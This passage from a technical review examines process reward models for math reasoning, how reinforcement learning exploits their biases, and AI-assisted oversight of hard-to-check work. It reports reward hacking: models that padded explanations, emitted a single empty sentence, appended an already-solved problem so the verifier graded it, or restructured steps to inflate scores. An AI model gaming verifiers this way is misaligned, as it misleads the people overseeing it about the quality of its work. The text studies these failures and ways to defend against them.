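PRISM did help with choosing answers. Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and up to 22% when the PRM guided a search step by step. Their MATH-500 tests used only 100 problems, and they weighted a majority vote by the PRM's scores instead of taking the top-scoring solution. The gains were largest for solutions by a Llama model, whose writing differs from the Qwen text most familiar to the PRM. The larger gains might reflect less reliance on familiar style,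 but the Llama solutions also differ in their mathematics.

### Training against a model that writes convincing errors

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the fixed set of wrong steps with errors from a generator, a model trained to write errors that the PRM misses. In this method, called APRM, the generator takes a correct step from a worked solution in the MATH training set and rewrites it to make it wrong. The PRM then judges the result. The generator earns 1 point if the PRM accepts the wrong step, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for an incorrect one. Half of the PRM's training steps are original correct ones, and the other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator.

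The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die has faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000 steps, it correctly found the chance of a 2 in each case, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their plain average, 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

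A set of rules, not a language model, decides whether a rewritten step is wrong. The rules check algebra, numbers, units and the conditions of theorems, mostly by comparing the rewrite with the original step. They also require the rewrite to be similar in wording and between half and twice as long as the original, which limits how much the PRM can rely on length as a cue. However, a rewrite can differ from the original and still be correct, as with the two solutions of $x^2 = 9$. The comparison would then mark a valid step as wrong and teach the PRM to reject it.

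The PRM might also learn to recognize wrong steps by their phrasing, because a Llama model wrote all of them, while the correct steps come from MATH's reference solutions. The rules on length and similarity cannot fully prevent this.

The main test used the PRM to guide four language models, with up to five samples per step. Juneja and colleagues report that accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average than with ReST-MCTS, the best of the other PRMs they trained. The unweighted average of the scores in their table gives a gain of 2.3 points. The listed averages do not match the individual scores, and the mismatch is largest for Gemma-3-27B, where the listed average for ReST-MCTS is 72.6 but its five scores average 79.9. Their claim that ordinary PRMs stop helping as the guided model gets stronger rests largely on the 72.6 figure, so this mismatch undermines it.

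The results across benchmarks are more encouraging. APRM did no better than ReST-MCTS on MATH500, which resembles its training problems, but beat it by about 5 points on OlympiadBench and 3 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes in its lay summary for the conference ICML 2026 that the PRM generalizes to new kinds of errors. However, the experiments tested it on new kinds of problems, which may contain familiar errors.

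The APRM paper tested step-level accuracy on part of PRM800K's test set, where APRM agreed with human labels more often than the other PRMs did. It did not test whether the PRMs could locate the first error. It gives an example of a wrong step that ReST-MCTS accepted and APRM flagged. The solution cancels $x - 1$ from a fraction and then sets $x = 1$, which amounts to dividing by zero.

APRM repeatedly missed theorems used outside their conditions. It passed a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term. It also passed one that applied Jensen's inequality, which here requires a concave function, to a function that is concave over only part of the range. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had difficulty producing such errors, so the PRM had little chance to learn them.

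### Correcting the labels

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, keep rollout labels but try to correct the wrong ones. In the earlier pens example, six of eight completions recover from the wrong subtraction, so that step gets a hard label of 1. Their method uses a language model to check whether each successful completion explicitly corrected the step. If it did, the completion counts as a failure for that step. All six would then count as failures, and the label would become 0.

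The opposite mistake occurs when a correct step gets a label of 0 because no completion manages to finish the problem. For this, the team trained a PRM on the filtered labels and had it rescore the training steps. Where its score $r$ differed from the label $y$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score became the new label:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

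Xie and colleagues repeated this three times, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.1. The procedure assumes that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong. They justify this assumption by saying that few wrong labels remain after filtering, but their check against human labels suggests that many do. With the models they used to build the training set, filtering raised label accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3%.

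Localization nevertheless improved greatly. The three PRMs below started from the same language model and learned from the same 128,000 solutions. The shares are averages over the four ProcessBench subsets:

| Labels | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 20% | 71% | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Filtered | 35% | 72% | 44.3 | 74.7% |
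| Filtered and relabelled | 47% | 74% | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Unlike PRISM, this method found more errors without rejecting more correct solutions, so it did more than make the PRM stricter. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 times 37. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final version scored it 35.8.

The final PRM still falls well short of the 73.5 that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores on ProcessBench, though that model was trained on about twelve times as many solutions. The final PRM also still rejects many correct solutions to hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it accepted 60.5% of correct solutions, compared with 60.1% before any correction. Relabelling was supposed to fix this bias against steps from which success is unlikely, but the PRM that supplied the new labels had the same bias.

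The improvement in choosing answers was much smaller. The final PRM's best-of-8 accuracy was 75.9%, practically the same as majority voting's 75.8%. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the PRM scored 65.4% and majority voting scored 66.3%.

### Tying each step to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the score means. Their conditional reward model, CRM, estimates $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ is the first to go wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is then

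$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

Suppose CRM assigns the values 0.02, 0.75 and 0.05 to the three steps of the wrong pens chain. $S$ falls from 0.98 to 0.245 at step 2 and ends at about 0.23. The correct division in step 3 cannot raise it. Multiplying 0.98 by 0.75 also gives a 73.5% chance that step 2 is the first error, which makes CRM well suited to localization. Adding restatements cannot raise a solution's score either, because each extra step multiplies $S$ by at most 1.

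However, CRM defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. If a solution does reach it, training pushes $h$ toward 0 at every step, so a faulty derivation with a right answer counts as sound throughout. Such derivations are common on hard problems, where this would be a serious source of wrong labels. CRM's training data also came from Math-Shepherd, so it carries the bias of rollout labels. The method strengthens the link to the expected answer.

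CRM's best-of-N results are modest. With 128 samples per MATH500 problem, a Qwen-based CRM chose a right answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. With eight samples, the ordinary PRM did better, at 54.2% compared with 53.0% for CRM. CRM was more effective at guiding a search, where its lead over the best alternative reached 4.2 points on MATH500 and 4.6 on Gaokao2023.

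Zhang, Shan and colleagues also varied how many wrong solutions had their first error labeled. Without any labels, accuracy fell from 47.0% with eight samples to 38.2% with 128, because a larger pool was more likely to include a bad solution that CRM overrated. With a tenth of the wrong solutions labeled, accuracy was 52.4% with eight samples and 47.6% with 128. Most of CRM's success therefore depends on learning where errors occur, and the link to the outcome is not enough by itself. But the team tested localization only by plotting scores for two solutions, not on a benchmark.

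The CRM paper also reports that CRM resisted a form of reward hacking in which a model repeats itself to gain reward. This is the closest any of the four papers comes to a test of style, but the protection depends on the reward formula. CRM rewards each step with $\log(1-h)$, and reward hacking returned when the team used $1-h$ instead, even though the underlying estimates still came from CRM. The result is therefore weak evidence that CRM itself is better at ignoring style.

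### Comparing the four repairs

| Method | What it changes | Locating the first error | Choosing or guiding solutions | Robustness to style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Objective and training pairs | No gain: ProcessBench F1 73.0 to 72.3 | Gains of up to 33% (best-of-N) | Not tested |
| APRM | Wrong steps in training | Not tested | About 2.3 points better than ReST-MCTS | Not tested |
| Noise-aware learning | Rollout labels | Large gain: F1 30.4 to 57.4 | 71.5% to 75.9%, level with majority voting | Not tested |
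| CRM | Link between steps and outcome | Two examples only | Small, mixed gains in best-of-N, larger in search | Only repetition during reinforcement learning |

A gain in one column does not imply a gain in another. PRISM improved the choice of answers without improving localization, while noise-aware learning nearly doubled the localization score but only caught up with majority voting at choosing answers. None of the teams padded or reworded solutions to test whether their verifier had become less sensitive to style. CoLD's length correction is the only fix in this report aimed directly at a surface feature.

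### What improves and what comes back

The best argument that the weakness can be fixed is that better labels can greatly improve localization with the same model and solutions. By changing only the labels, Xie and colleagues more than doubled the share of errors located. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports an average ProcessBench F1 of 27.7 with ordinary rollout labels and 36.6 with an alternative called PAV. Human step labels may not be necessary. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a PRM trained without them beat a prompted language model by 8 to 14 F1 points, depending on the subset. If poor localization were an unavoidable result of learning from examples, changing the labels on the same examples should not help this much.

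Robustness can improve as well, at least against known attacks. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for bad answers that a whole-answer reward model scores highly. The researchers added about 1,000 of these to the training data in each round, and after two rounds their search no longer succeeded. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that such training does not have to make reward models worse at their ordinary task.

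However, the gains tend not to extend beyond what the training examples cover. PRISM improved most on errors like its bad examples, and APRM missed misused theorems, which its generator struggled to write. Training on symbolic twins in logic did little for mathematics. The study of text-scoring models found that combining adversarial training methods gave broader protection than any single method, which implies that each leaves gaps on its own. Good localization does not guarantee robustness either, since restatements often inflated the averaged scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best open PRMs at finding natural errors. The three defences that Shihab and colleagues tried involved a trade-off between catching manipulated solutions and avoiding false alarms.

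Such gaps are to be expected when the training data doesn't separate errors from the cues that accompany them. For example, if every wrong number also conflicts with another number in the solution, a verifier that checks for conflicts fits the labels as well as one that checks the mathematics. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two verifiers. Counterfactual twins can, but only if someone has already thought of the cue to test. An adversary like APRM's generator could in principle find unknown cues, but it is limited by the errors it can write and the rules that label them.

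A direct test would exclude one kind of error from training, such as using a theorem when its conditions don't hold, and measure whether the verifier still catches it. None of the four papers reports such a test.

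## What happens when a model is trained on the verifier's scores

Developers also use step-level verifiers in reinforcement learning. A model writes solutions, the verifier scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the high-scoring ones. A cue that barely affects grading can become dominant, because the model writes more and more solutions that contain it.

### How a small bias grows

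Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and a solution with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the score differences. Suppose a model writes eight wrong solutions to a hard problem. The four plain ones score 0.10 and the four padded ones score 0.12. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 for the plain solutions and +1 for the padded ones. They would be the same if four wrong solutions scored 0 and four right ones scored 1. A bias of 0.02 is negligible in grading, but in this example it is the model's only training signal.

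The bias matters much less when the group contains right solutions. Suppose four right solutions score 0.90 and the other four are wrong, two plain and two padded. The advantages are 1.00 for the right solutions, −1.03 for the plain wrong ones and −0.97 for the padded ones, so the model learns mainly to be right. However, hard problems are common in training. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, got no right answer in its group on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems from a harder collection.

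Small effects also compound. If each training step raised the odds of padding by 5%, the share of padded solutions would rise from 1% to 57% after 100 steps.

### Errors a model can and cannot learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the solution is right, while a systematic error depends on something else about the question or solution, such as a particular word.

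A model cannot learn to cause random errors, because no change in its writing makes them more likely. They only weaken the signal. If a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong solutions and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong solutions is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

as Gupta and Joshi explain in their review of 58 studies. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong solutions at random has a $J$ of 0.5, so being right still pays.

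Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact answer checker, introduced one kind of error at a time, and trained two models on its rewards. The table gives the models' true accuracy afterwards:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
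| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two rows differ because the two words led the models to answer in different ways. The models trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum as usual. They stopped improving because every answer now earned full reward. The models trained on "python" wrote a short program and made up its output, so training reinforced a method that got the sum wrong.

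To predict such outcomes, the team measured a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that solutions containing it would get from an exact checker. They then repeated the experiment with three-word phrases:

| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Share of solutions before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
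| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

With the first phrase, the model repeated its instructions over and over and gave no answer. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse solutions, but it was less common, and rewards for correct answers made it even less common before the model could exploit it.

The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but training went worse. The team suggests that one-sided errors push the model towards over- or underestimating.

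Some systematic errors did little harm. When "python" triggered a false acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it. A checker that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths mostly just slowed training, because the models' answers rarely fell within that range. A PRM that favours longer steps would be easier to exploit, since a model only has to write more.

These errors were artificial, but similar things happen with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept solutions with a generic opening. After another model was trained on the judge's verdicts, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". They also describe faulty program tests that inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, so models do not exploit every systematic error.

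Reassuring results about training with imperfect verifiers often come from experiments with random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) randomly and independently flips an exact checker's verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also uses random flips and states that these controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". A PRM's preference for certain wording or lengths is a persistent error, so these results do not establish that training on a PRM's scores is safe.

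### Training on a PRM's scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, using PRM scores as the only reward and tracking accuracy separately. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the verifier, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

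That sentence contains no error, so a PRM trained to find errors is right to accept it. The mistake was to reward a response for having no errors, whether or not it solved the problem. Using the lowest step score as the reward made this worse, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. The collapse is therefore strong evidence against using such scores alone, but weak evidence that the Qwen PRM responds to style.

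The Skywork run is more informative about style. The team reworded the trained model's solutions to new AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came only from the mathematics, rewording should not have lowered them.

| Solutions scored by Skywork-1.5B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

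Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395, and rewording removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that. The share of the gain that depended on wording is

$$\frac{0.169}{0.395} = 43\%$$

The remaining 57% of the gain did not lead to right answers either. Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component, but it could include anything that rewording leaves unchanged, such as the number of steps or the amount of algebra. So surface features, broadly defined, may account for more than 43% of the gain.

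The figure could also be too high, because the team does not report scores for reworded solutions from the untrained model. If rewording lowered those scores from 0.246 to 0.196, the gain among reworded solutions would be 0.276, and the share due to wording would fall to 30%. The earlier style edits lowered Skywork's scores by only a few hundredths, but they cannot substitute for the missing scores because the team ran them on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and on different solutions. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimized to raise the score could make flawed solutions score highly, especially with the smaller Skywork model.

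The low accuracy alone is weak evidence about the PRMs. In the VeriGate experiments, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems even after training on MATH with an exact answer check. AIME was probably too hard for it under any reward, so little besides the biases in the scores could shape its training. It matters more that the scores rose so far without any matching improvement in the answers.

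### Training on problems the model can solve

In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues trained two models on easier problems. One reward was the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the other was an exact check of the final answer.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, answer check | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| 1.5B, PRM scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| 7B, answer check | 92.3% | 61.7% |
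| 7B, PRM scores | 92.0% | 61.0% |

The small model lost more than half its accuracy on problems it could otherwise solve, while the large one was almost unaffected. This is likely because the large model wrote more correct solutions, so it could get high scores by actually solving the problems.

On a set of especially hard problems, solutions from the model trained on the Qwen PRM's scores averaged 0.51 under that PRM but only 0.03 under a second PRM, Math-Shepherd. Solutions from a model trained with the team's own method averaged 0.20 under Qwen and 0.14 under Math-Shepherd. Both models got fewer than 2% of answers right. Better reasoning should raise both PRMs' scores, so the 0.51 probably reflects features that the Qwen PRM rewards and Math-Shepherd doesn't. The team also reports that the high-scoring solutions overused certain stylistic words.

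Training on a verifier's judgements can also work well. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the final verdicts of a generative PRM, which explained its mark for each step. The model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training on an exact answer check. Part of that lead is fragile, because it amounts to a single problem on each of two AIME sets. But a coin-flip reward produced no improvement, so the model did learn something from the verdicts.

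The result depended on strict format rules. Without them, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its solution. The PRM graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Two other exploits followed from how the team combined the step marks:

- **Share of correct steps:** the model split simple operations into many tiny steps.
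- **Reward divided by the number of steps:** the model put its whole solution into one step.

The PRM that was better at locating errors did not produce the better model. A version that labeled steps without explaining them scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.7 for the version that gave explanations, but the model trained on its scores averaged only 44.1%.

A step reward can improve answers while making the reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a very small model for each calculation that matched a reference solution. It solved 63.7% of GSM8K, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for the final answer. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model and 56% before training. Its solutions were also much longer than the reference ones.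 The sample is small, but the reward only compared numbers and had no learned stylistic bias, so longer and less coherent solutions do not always come from a verifier's bias.

### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

Outside artificial tasks, it is hard to know exactly how wrong a step-level verifier is. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute the verifier's error. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. A model must state the decision and name the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can determine which features matter in each case.

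The exact reward combines two measures: how many of the named features matter, and how many of the features needed to explain the decision the model named. The team replaced this reward with flawed versions and trained Qwen3-4B on each for 150 steps. The exact program scored every explanation in parallel. The model started at 0.731, and where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs:

| Verifier used for training | True score afterwards |
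|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that the model named the needed features | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature at random 30% of the time | 0.641 |
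| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the named features | 0.865 |

The second verifier cannot detect padding, since naming every feature is always enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, and by the end of training a typical one named eight features when only three mattered. In the first of two runs with this verifier, it gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every explanation already had the right decision and earned full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

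Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. They found that optimistic verifiers do more harm for the same amount of misranking. Let $s$ be the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and $u$ the share of training steps in which the scores differ at all. The loss in true score, compared with exact training, was roughly

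$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with $\beta$ = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With $s$ = 0.2 and $u$ = 0.6, an optimistic verifier would cost 0.22 and a pessimistic one 0.09.

An optimistic verifier rewards some incorrect work, so the model produces more of it and the verifier's errors become more frequent. A pessimistic verifier withholds reward from some correct work, which wastes part of the training but doesn't reinforce mistakes. The model may also learn to avoid the kinds of answers that the verifier wrongly rejects. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved at the math problems.

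Pessimistic errors still do harm. Random misreading at 15% did about as much damage as padding, because with ten features it corrupted about 80% of the scores. The verifier's scores were lower than the true ones, however, so the misreading did not create false confidence.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The team repeated the padding experiment in ten runs with other software and settings, some with a second model. The measured damage was above zero in all ten runs and clearly distinguishable from zero in seven, but it was smaller than the original 0.22, ranging from 0.02 to 0.10. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm per unit of misranking, about 3.2 times as much (uncertainty interval 1.0 to 10.5).

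By this definition, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B leans towards optimism, since it accepted most of the wrong steps in PRMBench and rejected few correct ones. Math-Shepherd rejects correct steps much more often. This may help explain another VeriGate result, in which the small model reached 36.2% on MATH500 after training on Math-Shepherd's scores but only 14.2% after training on Qwen's, even though Qwen's PRM is much better at locating errors. Two PRMs are too few to establish the cause, and Math-Shepherd's scores also differ in meaning because they predict success.

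An average can also hide an important error, because a verifier that is too strict on most solutions may still accept one kind of bad solution every time. A model can learn to exploit that single gap, but whether it does depends on the model. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the faulty rule did it no harm. The harm can also depend on the model's skill. In one comparison by Arunkumar and colleagues, a model learned to pad its solutions whether it started out weaker or stronger, but the damage was clear only when it started out stronger.

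### Adding exact checks

Occasional exact checks can prevent much of the damage. VeriGate uses the answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. Adding this rule to ordinary training on PRM scores raised the small model's GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0%.

Fewer checks may be enough if the exploit does not conflict with solving the problem. Egashira and colleagues largely restored final accuracy by using the exact checker on one training step in ten when the trigger word was "Certainly", but they needed it on every second step when the word was "python". The models usually kept the trigger word and learned to give right answers alongside it.

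*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that improved at first when trained on a language model's judgements, but then learned to get wrong solutions approved, so its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

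## What this means for supervising work that people cannot check themselves

Exact checks require a known answer, and much of the work people want to give AI systems has none. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise such work, usually by giving the human supervisor an AI assistant. This approach assumes that judging the assistance is easier than judging the work itself, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

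A step-level verifier fits this plan because it can direct a person's attention. Someone who can't follow a forty-step proof may still be able to check one step of it, but the verifier has to pick the right step. In the incorrect pens solution, the error is in step 2. If the verifier instead flags step 3, the division of 84 by 3, the supervisor will find that the division is correct and may well approve the solution.

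When a solution contains an error, a verifier that flags nothing can do more harm than one that flags the wrong step, because it gives the supervisor no reason to look anywhere. The supervisor can discover a misplaced flag by checking the flagged step, but to find a missed error they would have to check the whole solution, which they could not do without help.

### How difficulty changes what acceptance means

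Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions to fairly easy problems, 500 are correct. The verifier accepts 450 of those and 100 of the wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted solutions are correct. On harder problems, only 100 of 1,000 solutions are correct. The same verifier now accepts 90 correct solutions and 180 wrong ones, so only 33% of the accepted solutions are correct.

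In general, if a share $p$ of the solutions are correct and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the correct ones and $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + \alpha\,(1-p)}$$

Now suppose polished writing raises false acceptance from 20% to 80%:

| Solutions that are correct | Accepted solutions that are correct, plain writing | The same, polished writing |
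|---|---|---|
| Half | 82% | 53% |
| A tenth | 33% | 11% |

On the hard problems, the verifier is then almost useless, since accepting every solution without looking would give 10%.

The 80% figure is a deliberately bad case. Style usually moved scores by much less than that in the tests with reworded and padded solutions. A figure that high becomes more plausible after a model has trained on the verifier's scores, because the model tends to write whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

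The example's figures for plain writing almost exactly match those of gpt-oss-120b, which, on the Olympiad-level solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, accepted 88% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted 86% of the correct ones and 6% of the wrong ones. If a tenth of the solutions were correct, 61% of those GPT-5 accepted would be correct. To raise that share to 90% with the same mix of solutions, a verifier that accepts nine in ten correct solutions could accept at most 1.1% of the wrong ones.

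Easy work creates the opposite problem. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct, the verifier in the example flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. More than half of its flags are false alarms, and a supervisor who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop checking the flags.

### Research papers with a broken argument

Supervisors will need help with work that is closer to research papers than to competition problems. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested AI reviewers on matched versions of the same papers, like the counterfactual twins of a mathematics solution. They started with 133 papers that major AI and language-processing conferences had accepted between 2023 and 2025. Language models produced 391 copies with a broken argument and 540 with only surface changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences,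 small language errors or a different layout.

After the damaging edits, a paper's evidence no longer supported its claims. In one paper, the edit lowered ChatGPT's consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807, which was too low to support the conclusion. In another, the edit changed a claim that a model beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models into a claim that it beat all existing models.

Twelve automatic reviewers then wrote reports on the originals and the edited copies. Nine were prompted models (including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3), one was a multi-agent system, and two were models fine-tuned on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych measured how each edit changed the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall rating. A reviewer that noticed the broken arguments should have reacted more strongly to them than to the surface changes. None of the twelve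 did so to a statistically significant degree on any of the three measures.

The differences were also small. Dycke and Gurevych divided the gap between the two reactions by the usual spread in a reviewer's reactions to surface changes. The result, averaged over the three measures, was between 0.02 and 0.13 for the twelve reviewers, compared with 1.70 for a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its rating.

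Surface changes altered the reviews' content. In a sample of 48 papers, reviews of the original and of a restyled copy shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the reviewer. The average ratings hardly changed, though, so the reviewers were more inconsistent than biased towards a particular style.

This is good evidence that a general AI review is not a check of a paper's argument, but it does not show that the reviewers never noticed a flaw. The simulated reviewer caught every flaw and only paraphrased its other comments, so its reaction was easy to detect. If a real reviewer caught one flaw in ten, the variation between its own reports could have hidden the effect. Human annotators judged that 90% of the damaging edits harmed the paper's soundness, but their agreement was low, and no human reviewers took the same test.

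Unlike a step-level verifier, the reviewers had to write a complete report covering novelty and presentation, and nobody asked them to check whether each conclusion followed from the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on Olympiad-level solutions when it had to mark every step, so the same models might do better on papers if given a narrower task. The models in the test are also much weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

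### Research proposals and expert judgement

Some work has no error for a verifier to locate. A research proposal, for example, can be coherent throughout and still not be worth doing. For such work, supervisors can only compare a model's judgement with that of experts, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does for proposals in AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for judgements made with strong confidence. The team then limited how often each proposal could appear and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least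 two points, which left 92 pairs.

Other researchers' scores matched the labels for these pairs about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Because there are so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is only narrowly above chance. No other model tested was clearly above chance.

One cause of the models' mistakes resembles a verifier's reliance on an easy cue. The models, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal fit the question it was written for. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that fit in 42% of cases. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall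 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about four of the other 18, far fewer than the nine expected by chance.

The order of the proposals mattered too. Swapping them changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

Baig and colleagues think that future models could match researchers, partly because Fable 5 did better on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

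The labels record experts' preferences, and the proposals they preferred may not be the ones that would have turned out best. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before their discussions, and a reader in the online debate about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% applies only to pairs on which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference. Baig and colleagues found much less agreement on the other pairs, so for many proposals there may be no expert consensus for a verifier to match.

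### Do critiques help people find flaws?

A verifier could be unreliable on its own and still be useful to a person who checks what it reports. Saunders and colleagues, who were among the first to test this, trained language models to criticize short summaries of stories and articles, then asked people to find flaws in summaries with or without the models' critiques. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find the flaws that other people had planted in misleading summaries.

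Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the critiques. Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect that an answer was flawed with their ability to name the flaw. They found no clear sign that naming was catching up with detection as models grew larger, so a model may detect that an answer is flawed without directing anyone to the flaw.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to quote suspicious passages and explain what was wrong with each. To get errors with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and check that an existing critic sometimes missed them.

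CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

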